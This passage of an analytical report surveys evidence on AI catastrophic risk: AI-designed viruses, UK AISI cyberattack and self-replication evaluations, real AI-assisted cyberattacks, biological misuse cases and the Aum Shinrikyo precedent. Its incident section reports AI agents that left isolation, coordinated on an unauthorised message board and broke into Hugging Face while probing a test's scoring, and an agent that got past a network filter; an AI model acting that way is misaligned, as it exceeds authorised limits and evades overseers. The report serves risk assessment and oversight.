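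The originality of the designs is disputed. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a pseudonymous writer with some academic background in bacteriophages, compares the model to one trained on 134 copies of a famous poem that produces a variation when given the opening. On this view, the researchers showed that a model can rewrite a genome well represented in its training data, which is much less than inventing a virus.

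For the risk of an attack, the originality of the designs may matter less than the ability to test them. The researchers could test each design on bacteria, but someone who wanted to create a new human disease would have no comparable test. If Montague is right, finding out how a new agent spreads among people is by far the hardest step. The bacteriophages are good evidence that AI can help with design, at least for a small and well-studied virus, but very weak evidence about the whole process, from design to attack.

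Design tools are also hard to use at present. A writer for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects such tools to become easier to use over the next few years, as AI agents learn to run them and explain the output in plain language. If he is right, a general-purpose agent could give untrained users the benefit of many existing design tools at once, even if none of the tools had improved. Active Site suggests that its method could be extended to such tools and to more skilled users, such as doctoral students.

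Tests of the largest chatbots could miss progress of this kind. A fairly small model can design bacteriophages if its developers train it on the right biological data, so a dangerous design model could come from outside the companies that publish system cards. According to Transformer, most design tools are open-source and have no safeguards.

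## Experiments on autonomous replication and multi-step cyberattacks

Researchers can reset a simulated company network after every attempt, so they can test each new AI model on the same attack at little cost. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has done this with models released between August 2024 and July 2026, providing repeated measurements that laboratory trials in biology lack. Tests of autonomous replication have been less consistent, and most have covered one skill at a time.

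### A 32-step attack, model by model

AISI's simulated network, The Last Ones, has four sections and about 20 computers. An AI agent starts connected to the network but without passwords, and must steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, and agents earn credit for each milestone, so a failed run still shows how far the agent got. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

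The results below come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Anterola and colleagues, and a joint British and American test of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The last column gives the calculated share of runs that an agent with that average would complete if every step were equally hard.

| Model | Released | Average steps reached | Runs completed | Expected share completed if steps were equally hard |
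|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |

The early models had less chance to finish because GPT-4o could use at most 10 million tokens and only five of Opus 4.5's runs went to the full 100 million.

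No model completed the whole attack until April 2026. Mythos Preview then finished it in three of ten runs, and by May a newer version had finished it in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Progress was visible earlier in the average number of steps completed, which had risen from under 2 to 16, half of the attack, before any model finished.

With only ten runs per model, the April completions alone were weak evidence of a jump. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had been equally likely to finish, all three completions would still have come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The rise in average steps from 16 to 22 made the evidence more convincing. For the newer version's six completions, the equivalent chance is about one in 185.

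The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and Anterola and colleagues report two completions in ten runs for GPT-5.5, while AISI later reported three. AISI attributes Mythos Preview's higher score to the newer version of the model but does not explain the change for GPT-5.5, which is well within the uncertainty of a ten-run test. The Mythos Preview figures in Anterola and colleagues are more misleading because they combine results from two versions of the model. They list six completions next to an average of 22 steps, but AISI reported that average for the earlier version, which had only three completions.

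Every model in the table completed fewer runs than it would have if the steps were equally hard. The most likely reason is that a few difficult steps stop many runs in the same place. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that the step count can't show whether a stalled model lacks hacking skill or can't keep a long plan going. The average number of steps was a good sign that models would complete full runs, but it made this seem closer than it was.

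Success also depends on how much the attacker spends. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59% when a model can use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million, with no sign of levelling off. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker who pays for more tokens might finish an attack that the same model fails in AISI's test, so a model could cross a harm threshold some time after its release.

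The ability to finish the attack soon spread beyond closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 could finish the attack and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Anyone can download Kimi K3, so its developer can't withdraw it. Defenders had only about three months between the first completion by a closed model and the first by a model that can't be withdrawn. By then four closed models had finished the attack, the best two in six and seven of ten runs, and the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

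Finishing The Last Ones is easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI gives the agent initial access to the network and makes sure a route to the database exists. No defenders respond, and the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but draws no conclusion about well-defended ones.

### Skill at single tasks

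AISI also tests models on isolated problems, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in one program. In his 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Mahmoud Ghanem explained that AISI started building whole networks because these problems were too simple, unrealistic, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring.

Tests of separate problems and of multi-step attacks give different results. GPT-5.4 solved 52% of AISI's hardest separate problems but never completed the 32-step attack. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of the problems and completed the attack two or three times in ten.

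Even nearly perfect scores on long problems did not guarantee a completed attack. AISI has six problems that it expects to take a human expert at least eight hours each. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and it solved the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Yet it failed at least seven in ten runs of the 20-hour attack.

Two models with similar scores on separate problems can also perform differently on a full attack. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on AISI's separate problems, but got only as far as Opus 4.5 in the 32-step attack. Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reported a similar pattern in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. In its tests, GLM-5.2 often completed the first stages of a challenge but never solved one.

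### A harder network, solved at first use

AISI next spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated research company with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. In December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, with one other run cut short by an infrastructure fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, failed every time.

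This change was far more abrupt than the one on The Last Ones, where the best models still fail some runs. AISI also had less warning, because it had no earlier partial scores to extrapolate from. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying, "It was solved the first time we used it." Partial scores give warning only if testers start using a hard enough test before models can solve it.

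Scores on separate skills would not have given much warning either. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Irregular did not test the individual steps of Zero Energy, but a gain of a few points on tests that a model has nearly mastered can accompany a change from always failing to always succeeding at a longer task.

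Zero Energy was still easier than AISI had intended because of a configuration mistake. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the mistake let the models reach protected parts of the network without first breaking into its outer computers. The network had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had switched off one built-in Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

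Other conditions probably limited the models' performance. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, so cost is unlikely to deter many attackers.

### The Fudan experiments

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had already claimed in December 2024 that AI could replicate itself, in the paper *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They gave two open-weight models software for running commands on a computer and told them to make copies of themselves. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in nine. In a 2025 follow-up, the Fudan group reported that 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded, including some with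 models small enough to run on a personal computer.

A trial counted as successful if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. Critics objected that copying files and starting a program is routine work for a coding assistant. The models already had their own weights and a suitable machine, so they did not have to earn money, pass an identity check or break into anything, and nobody was trying to remove the copy.

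The criticism of the title is right, because the experiments did not test most of what autonomous replication requires. They are still useful evidence about one step, starting a working copy. If fairly weak models could already do that in 2024, it is unlikely to be what limits replication now.

### RepliBench and the rise in component scores

In April 2025 Sid Black and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, which has 20 groups of tasks covering four parts of autonomous replication: obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a developer's systems, starting a copy on new computers, and keeping it running there. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success in 15 of the groups, but in only 9 when given the hardest version of each task.

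Those scores count a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds on 7% of its tries has about an even chance of meeting that standard, so some of the 15 groups may have contained tasks that the model usually failed. Allowing ten tries may be reasonable for renting a server, but it is generous for stealing weights, because a developer who notices the first attempt can block the rest.

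No model passed the identity checks, and the next weakest area was durability. The models could copy weights past simple security but struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but progress in the weak areas or human help could soon change this.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on such component tasks had risen from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. AISI still judged that a replication attempt was unlikely to succeed in the real world, where a model would have to complete several of these tasks in a row undetected.

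The average score has risen a lot, but it isn't enough to determine how close models are to replicating. A model that scores 60% could have a 60% chance of succeeding at each task, in which case it would occasionally complete a short sequence of them. Or it could always succeed at 60% of the tasks and always fail the rest, in which case it would never replicate if replication required any of the tasks it fails.

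In early 2025, the identity check was a bottleneck only for an agent that had to rent computers by itself. Every agent needs its copies to last, whether it rents computers or hijacks them, so making copies last is more likely to be a general bottleneck.

### Agents that copied a model to another machine

The self-copying experiments of 2026 come closer to the whole sequence, because an agent had to both break into a computer and start a working model on it. In tests by Air and colleagues, the success rate rose from 16% with Claude Opus 4.5 to 81% with Opus 4.6.

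In AISI's 32-step attack, the same change of model raised the average number of steps completed only from 11 to 16, and neither model ever finished. Yet the same advance in general ability had made the shorter task routine, so a regulator who saw only the longer test would have thought that Opus 4.6 still lacked an ability it had already acquired.

The self-copying test leaves out much of the difficulty of replication, because the agents did not have to steal weights and the targets were deliberately vulnerable. Success rates can also rise without a new model, as they did when Zhou and Freeman's agents left notes for their successors.

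### How well the parts predicted the whole

In the 32-step attack, a model's average progress predicted success fairly well because it measured progress through the attack itself. To reach step 16, an agent had to retain everything it had learned in the previous 15 steps. RepliBench starts each task afresh, so its scores leave out the errors that build up when each task depends on the last. Comparing GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 suggests that this difference is important, because the two were equally skilled at separate problems, yet one finished five steps behind the other in the attack.

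Models also progressed from completing individual steps to completing the whole task much faster in cyberattacks than in replication. In February 2026 the best model got halfway through the 32-step attack on average, and by May another model was finishing it in more than half of its attempts. Success on individual replication tasks had passed 60% with models from 2025. More than a year later, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which an agent obtains machines and its own weights, starts a copy and keeps it running while someone tries to remove it. The slower progress on replication may reflect a real bottleneck, or only the lack of a test that combines all the steps.

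Avoiding detection may be part of that bottleneck. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evasion and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, while scores on the other skills reached 100%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

Poor evasion would limit replication much more than it would limit a single break-in. An intruder with a 52% chance of getting past a single check would less than double its success rate by becoming perfect at evasion. A copy that has to get past ten such checks to stay running would survive about once in 700 attempts. If its chance of passing each check rose to 90%, it would survive about one time in three.

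## What the incidents recorded so far show

Simulated attacks harm nobody, so only records of real incidents can show whether harm is rising and whether small cases come before large ones. By December 2026, there were many recorded AI-assisted cyberattacks, a few cases in which AI agents attacked real computers without permission, and apparently no confirmed biological attacks that depended on AI.

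### Cyberattacks up to August 2026

The early cases involved ordinary crime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation that used Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It also described a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware made with AI.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and had succeeded at a few. Claude did most of the work in these attacks. Around the turn of the year, an attacker used AI coding agents to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal large amounts of private data.

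Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the espionage group's methods. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, criminals who steal data and demand payment not to publish it, used AI agents for nearly all the work of stealing data belonging to about 200 customers of one software company. In another case, attackers reached the data of thousands of organisations through a single supplier.

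The number of victims overstates what AI added, because even before AI agents existed, thieves who broke into a shared supplier could reach thousands of its customers. The labour saved is better evidence of what AI added. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. After studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse, Anthropic concluded that high-risk attackers now differ from the rest in how they organise the AI's work rather than in technical skill.

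Fraud also expanded, and people were less likely to notice it. Over two weeks in April 2026, a Chinese app studio used more than 4,700 AI personas to chat with at least 25,000 people on dating apps that advertised human partners. Scammers had already used AI to write dating messages in 2025, so only the scale was new. Users had no way to tell the personas from real people, so few could have reported the fraud.

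### The rise in autumn 2026

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Many attackers were using ARTEX, a free program for authorised security tests that has several AI agents carry out a break-in together. *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks on Banks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that criminals had used it since at least August and that some gained privileged access in under three hours. One campaign against South Korean financial institutions stole personal information about some 67,000 people.

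In November Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against operators of critical infrastructure, though The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports no major disruption. Italy's national response team saw agents break into many systems within a few hours. Britain had not yet had the most serious kind of case, an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure, but NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) predicts such attacks there within two years.

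The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting old weaknesses, such as default passwords, and that the tools gave them no new capability. It attributed the rise to freely available attack programs combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. If that is right, harm rose because someone had made existing abilities easier to use, and testing each new model would not have predicted it. Better models may also have contributed, since the open model Kimi K3 had come out in July.

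The original version of ARTEX was no longer available on GitHub after 8 October, but copies and a commercial edition stayed in circulation. NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) advises organisations on how to defend themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, most of this advice is ordinary good practice, such as knowing which systems are exposed to the internet and locking down as many as possible.

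About a week later the NCSC followed it with a much more alarming post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The two warnings are compatible, because criminals that autumn were mostly using abilities that had existed for some time, whereas the best models had only just solved AISI's hardest simulated network. Incidents therefore tend to reflect what models could do some time earlier.

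### Whether the damage grew by degrees

The longest series of incident counts shows little sign of a sudden jump. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, tracked about 1,500 extortion incidents in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026, according to *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, Adevărul's summary in Romanian of a Financial Times analysis. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 10,000 incidents, 41% more than 2025. That is only slightly faster than the average growth of 36% a year over the previous five years. Not all the attacks involved AI, and the company found no fully automated ones among those it analysed.

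The number of serious incidents recorded in Britain fell. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that the NCSC counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2026. Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four ‘nationally significant’ cyber attacks every week* gives 204 for the year before. The agency may have changed how it counts, and both years ended before the autumn rise. Still, these figures don't support the idea that the first year of agent-run attacks brought a surge in serious harm to Britain.

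The number of incidents is a poor guide to total harm, however, because a few large events can cause more harm than all the others combined. Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* reports that hackers took $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency platform Binance in 2026, the largest theft in history, though it does not attribute the theft to AI. If each of the 7,500 extortion incidents had cost its victim $100,000, together they would have cost less than an eighth as much.

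AI's role is also uncertain in the attacks that did physical damage. Attackers disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026, and the next month *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) described a wave of attacks on such targets. In October, an attack on more than 700 French businesses started fires and shut down refrigeration. An Israeli article, ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, links that attack to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It also reports that the security company Claroty used AI to reproduce, in 28 minutes, half a year of research on industrial cooling systems. Claroty's result makes it plausible that AI helped the attackers, but nobody has proved that it did.

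AI can also cause damage by helping defenders, and a count of attacks would not include this harm. It now finds software flaws so fast that administrators struggle to fix them all, and American officials have linked hurried updates to outages at Microsoft, in air traffic and at the National Security Agency.

For cyberattacks, smaller visible incidents seem to have come first. Investigators saw more than a year of them, as AI took over more of the work and more kinds of attackers used it. These incidents are weaker evidence against a steep rise in harm later, because the worst confirmed attacks by AI agents on critical infrastructure were break-ins that caused no major disruption.

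### Agents that attacked without orders

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of cyberattack skills, some of the AI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be finding out how the test's scoring program worked.

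The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. These breaches were smaller than the Hugging Face attack but of the same kind, and at least some of them probably happened before it. But the public learned of them only after the attack, so they could not serve as an early warning.

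The attack may have involved 700 agents because OpenAI was running 1,200, not because AI had suddenly become more capable. If OpenAI had run 12 agents and the same share had joined in, there would have been seven attackers. A small group might also have failed where a large one succeeded, as in Crawley and Tanaka's model.

Kapoor and Narayanan consider the harm from that summer's incidents small. In response to the incidents, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

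Despite these measures, on 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and paused other work in which its most capable models use tools. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By December AISI was publishing results for a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies evidently will slow down after a harmless-looking incident, at least for weeks. Governments demanded less of them. In September six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force.

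No case of self-sustaining AI replication appears to be public. The closest may be a campaign that Amazon recorded on decoy computers in October and early November. Agents, probably running ARTEX, searched for access keys to commercial AI models, and the stolen keys gave them the model access for further searches. Such a campaign can sustain its own growth if each key leads to more than one new key before its owner cancels it. Amazon could not verify what the agents achieved outside its decoys, so the number of new keys found per stolen key is unknown. Even if the campaign did grow this way, human criminals would control the budget, so it would not show AI copies surviving on their own.

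### Possible biological misuse

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases of possible biological weapons work on its platform. It believes it was the first company to publish such evidence about its own platform.

| Subject of the research | What the users did | How much Claude helped |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Applied for a grant to study changes that would help it spread and evade immunity | A filter blocked the application; Claude later edited research documents |
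| Bird flu in mammals | Exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks | A little, because filters confined the work to weak models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | A great deal, since the stated aim was to weaken a virus |
| Animal venoms | Designed molecules that could relieve pain or paralyse | Mostly without obstruction |
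| Toxins | Redesigned them for a national programme and kept their identities vague in reports | Mostly without obstruction |

The users were working scientists who had evaded Anthropic's ban on access from their countries, and some had state support. Anthropic does not accuse them of intending harm, and much of the work could have led to medicines. The company withheld names and countries, so outsiders can't check its account. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

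None of the five is a precursor incident in the strict sense, because nobody attacked or tried to attack anyone. They are evidence of demand from trained researchers, whom AI may help first, but they provide almost no evidence about whether AI could enable a novice to cross a harm threshold.

Armed groups have used chatbots to help develop weapons. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a University of Cambridge study from July 2026 found that Boko Haram militants had used five companies' AI tools for propaganda, combat operations and the design of explosive devices. Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen using Claude to write guidance software for rockets. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

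Investigators can learn from early attempts like that failed launch. It came to light because the group was using a model that its developer was monitoring. But conventional weapons are a poor guide to biological ones, since the group already had expertise and hardware, and a rocket's failure is immediately obvious.

Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own or releasing a pathogen. The more likely danger is a person who gets help from AI, but no attack of that kind seems to have been publicly confirmed either.

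### What safeguards hide

A lack of recorded incidents can mean that AI models give little help or that safeguards stop people from getting it. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had helped little. But its filters had pushed the researcher onto Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, so the case doesn't show how much its best models could have helped. Anthropic also found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in any of its cases, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Those models had stronger safeguards, and some were not available to the public.

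Suppose a new closed model would lead to 20 small incidents a year without safeguards, and its safeguards prevent 95% of them, so institutions see one a year. Three months later, another developer releases an equally capable open model, and the rate rises to 20 a year. The chance of no incidents in those three months is 78%, so institutions would probably see a sudden jump from zero even though the best AI had not improved. The gap between closed and open models was also about three months for AISI's 32-step attack.

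For small harms, this makes the record late but still useful, because incidents involving open models eventually show what closed models could already do. The delay is more dangerous if an open model is already above the harm threshold when it is released, because safeguards on closed models will have prevented the milder incidents that might have led institutions to prepare. Narayanan's worry about a society without an "immune system" applies here, but removing safeguards to get more warnings would mean accepting real harm.

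The gap between closed and open models may also shrink because developers copy from each other. Anthropic says that seven Chinese companies have trained models on Claude's answers without permission since its first disclosure in February. In its own experiments, a model trained this way could gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied conversations contained little about those subjects, and the safeguards did not carry over. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from doing this, but independent researchers could test the claim by repeating the experiment.

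Some users do not have to wait for an open model. The platform that served the chikungunya researchers sent a more permissive competitor the questions that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts involved, the platform's operator was back within days. Safeguards at one company can therefore keep an incident out of that company's records without preventing it.

In biology, chatbot companies also can't see what people do with specialised design models on their own computers. One common task is designing proteins that bind to a target. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks says that one in a thousand of these designs worked in 2022 and half worked in 2025. A small team can now do work that once involved more failed attempts than it could manage. He adds that every route to releasing a virus still requires a trained technician, though tens of thousands of people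 have the skills.

### Who does the reporting

Most of the record consists of what companies and victims chose to disclose. The number of biological cases published by AI companies rose from zero before September 2026 to five afterwards. This happened mainly because one company decided to publish, so the increase is not evidence of a jump in misuse. Anthropic also picked its most notable and novel cases, so their increasing sophistication from one report to the next partly reflects that selection.

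The Swiss figures have a similar problem because they depend on companies coming forward voluntarily. The victims reported all five attacks within a few days. These are the first cases that Switzerland has confirmed, and earlier ones may have gone unrecognised. The Italian response team says an agent's individual actions can look like normal traffic, so a company may not know what attacked it.

Counts of attack tools cannot replace counts of incidents. Researchers found more than 1,600 exposed ARTEX control panels by early November, and the security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running programs of this general kind. Some belong to legitimate testers, and nobody knows how many attacks each one launches. Yearly counts of the same kind of incident by the same team, such as Orange Cyberdefense's, are better for detecting a sudden rise, but they do not isolate AI's contribution.

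### An epidemic that nobody traces to AI

Researchers at MIRI argue that even a catastrophe might be missing from the record of AI incidents. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from and where the 1918 influenza began. After a deliberate release, investigators would have to establish that it was deliberate, find the people responsible, and then discover that AI had made a difference. If each step had a 50% chance of success, only one in eight AI-assisted epidemics would be recorded as such. Anthropic similarly argues that a deliberate release of chikungunya would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary outbreak, because the virus circulates naturally.

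An AI company's logs could settle the last question, but the company might have deleted conversations that its filters did not flag, and a filter that failed to stop the attacker may also have failed to flag the conversation. The attacker might have spread the work over several accounts or used an open model. The company might also prefer not to disclose what it knows.

Cyberattacks are easier to trace to AI because agents often work faster than people can, and a developer may detect them during the attack. Even then, it can remain uncertain whether AI was involved, as in the French attack.

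MIRI's researchers treat attribution as one of several conditions for a successful *warning shot*, an event that leads to effective action against the danger of superintelligence. The event has to happen early enough, it has to be sudden, shocking and unexpected, and people have to blame AI for it. The public must then turn against further AI development, and a workable policy must be ready to adopt. The researchers think an AI-assisted pandemic would be shocking, but they expect that people wouldn't blame AI for it and that governments would use more AI to fight disease. They expect attacks on infrastructure to become familiar and to lead to the use of AI for defence.

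Events in autumn 2026 partly support their account. Governments responded to the wave of attacks run by AI agents with advice about passwords and exposed systems, and the NCSC expects AI to eventually be the best defence. The Hugging Face attack fits less well. It did little damage, but the clearest pauses of the year followed it, perhaps because it was clear to everyone that AI agents had carried it out. This is only one case, but it suggests that a minor incident with an obvious cause may change more than a serious one whose cause is disputed.

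MIRI's test is also stricter than asking whether institutions learn. If an attack led to better vaccines, air filtration or network security but AI development continued, MIRI would count it as a failed warning shot. Narayanan and Kapoor would see the same measures as evidence that society was adapting as it should. Which judgement is right depends on whether such defences can stop the next danger.

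## Precursors in the history of earlier attacks and accidents

The record of AI incidents covers only a few years and contains no catastrophe. Older technologies have longer records, and where these include a catastrophe, researchers can check whether smaller incidents of the same kind came first and whether anyone learned from them.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that wanted to hasten the end of the world, had been attempting mass murder for five years when its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. The attack killed 14 people and injured more than 6,000.

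Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme began with biological weapons. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* traces it to 1990, when the cult spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Members then brewed perhaps 450 tonnes of what they hoped was botulinum toxin and sprayed it from trucks near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police noticed nothing.

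In 1993, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult sprayed a suspension of anthrax bacteria from the roof of their eight-storey headquarters (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004, *Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993*). On 1 July, neighbours made 118 complaints about the smell. Officials, whom the cult had already refused to let inside, photographed the mist and refrigerated a sample of the fluid, but microbiologists didn't test it until six years later. The sample contained a strain used to vaccinate animals, and a survey of local doctors found no cases of anthrax.

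Aum Shinrikyo's botulinum attacks gave no warning because nobody outside the cult knew of them. Its anthrax attack was highly visible, and the city kept a sample, but officials took it for a nuisance.

In June 1994 the Aum cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto and killed seven people. Takashi Kakimi, who oversaw the investigation, published a book about the police response in 2025. According to *Why Couldn’t the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, a review of the book on Nippon.com, the local police at first suspected a resident. By early August they knew that the casualties included a judge in a case involving Aum, and that someone linked to the cult had bought chemicals suitable for making sarin. On 16 November a police laboratory found sarin residue in soil collected near an Aum site.

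The Tokyo attack came four months later. Senior officers spent much of that time worrying about the danger to their men, the need for protective clothing, and which regional force had the authority to act. They set a raid for 22 March, but the cult attacked two days earlier, apparently to create a diversion.

Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Matsumoto was an unusually clear precursor to its attack on the Tokyo subway nine months later. Before the second attack, police had already linked the cult to sarin. They had enough information to act but had not decided to do so. Police had delayed the cult's weapons work once before, without knowing about the weapons. When they arrested three leaders over a land purchase in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled the weapons facilities. The cult did not resume biological work until 1992.

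All of Aum's biological attacks failed, so anyone who tracked only those attacks would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the cult's record. The failures showed the cult's intentions but not the method that would eventually work. Bleek argues that failed attacks may be early signs of more successful ones.

### Why the cult's biological weapons failed

The Aum Shinrikyo cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, plenty of money, large fermenters and a laboratory with an electron microscope. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, concluded that biological weapons may be far harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed. Bergen (2026) still cites Aum as a reason for scepticism about large attacks by terrorist groups.

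*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) is based partly on interviews with former members of the cult, some of them on death row. According to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The cult's leading biologist had trained with viruses, not bacteria.

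Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, find the same kind of barrier among professionals. They cite Kathleen Vogel's interviews with the scientists who built a poliovirus from its published genetic sequence in 2002. One crucial step depended on craft skills, and the published instructions did not show how difficult it was.

Aum's case is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge than people often assume, because the cult failed for several reasons. Bleek thinks it most likely never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium. It also appears to have contaminated its cultures, and its homemade sprayer worked badly. Some of these failures reflect a lack of practical skill, but others were errors of judgement that a competent adviser might have corrected, such as using a vaccine strain in the hope of making it lethal by genetic engineering. Bleek attributes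 the outcome as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task.

Help with one stage does little for an attacker who is bad at all of them, so the case is somewhat reassuring about AI that removes a single obstacle. It is much less reassuring about AI that can advise on the whole project, because such an attacker gains a great deal from help with every stage.

Even the Tokyo sarin attack went badly for the cult. Members had planned to spray the liquid as a fine mist, which could have killed hundreds of people or more, according to Transformer. Instead they punctured plastic bags of sarin with umbrella tips and let it leak onto the floor. The attack might have been a precursor to something worse if the police had not arrested the leaders afterwards.

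### The anthrax letters

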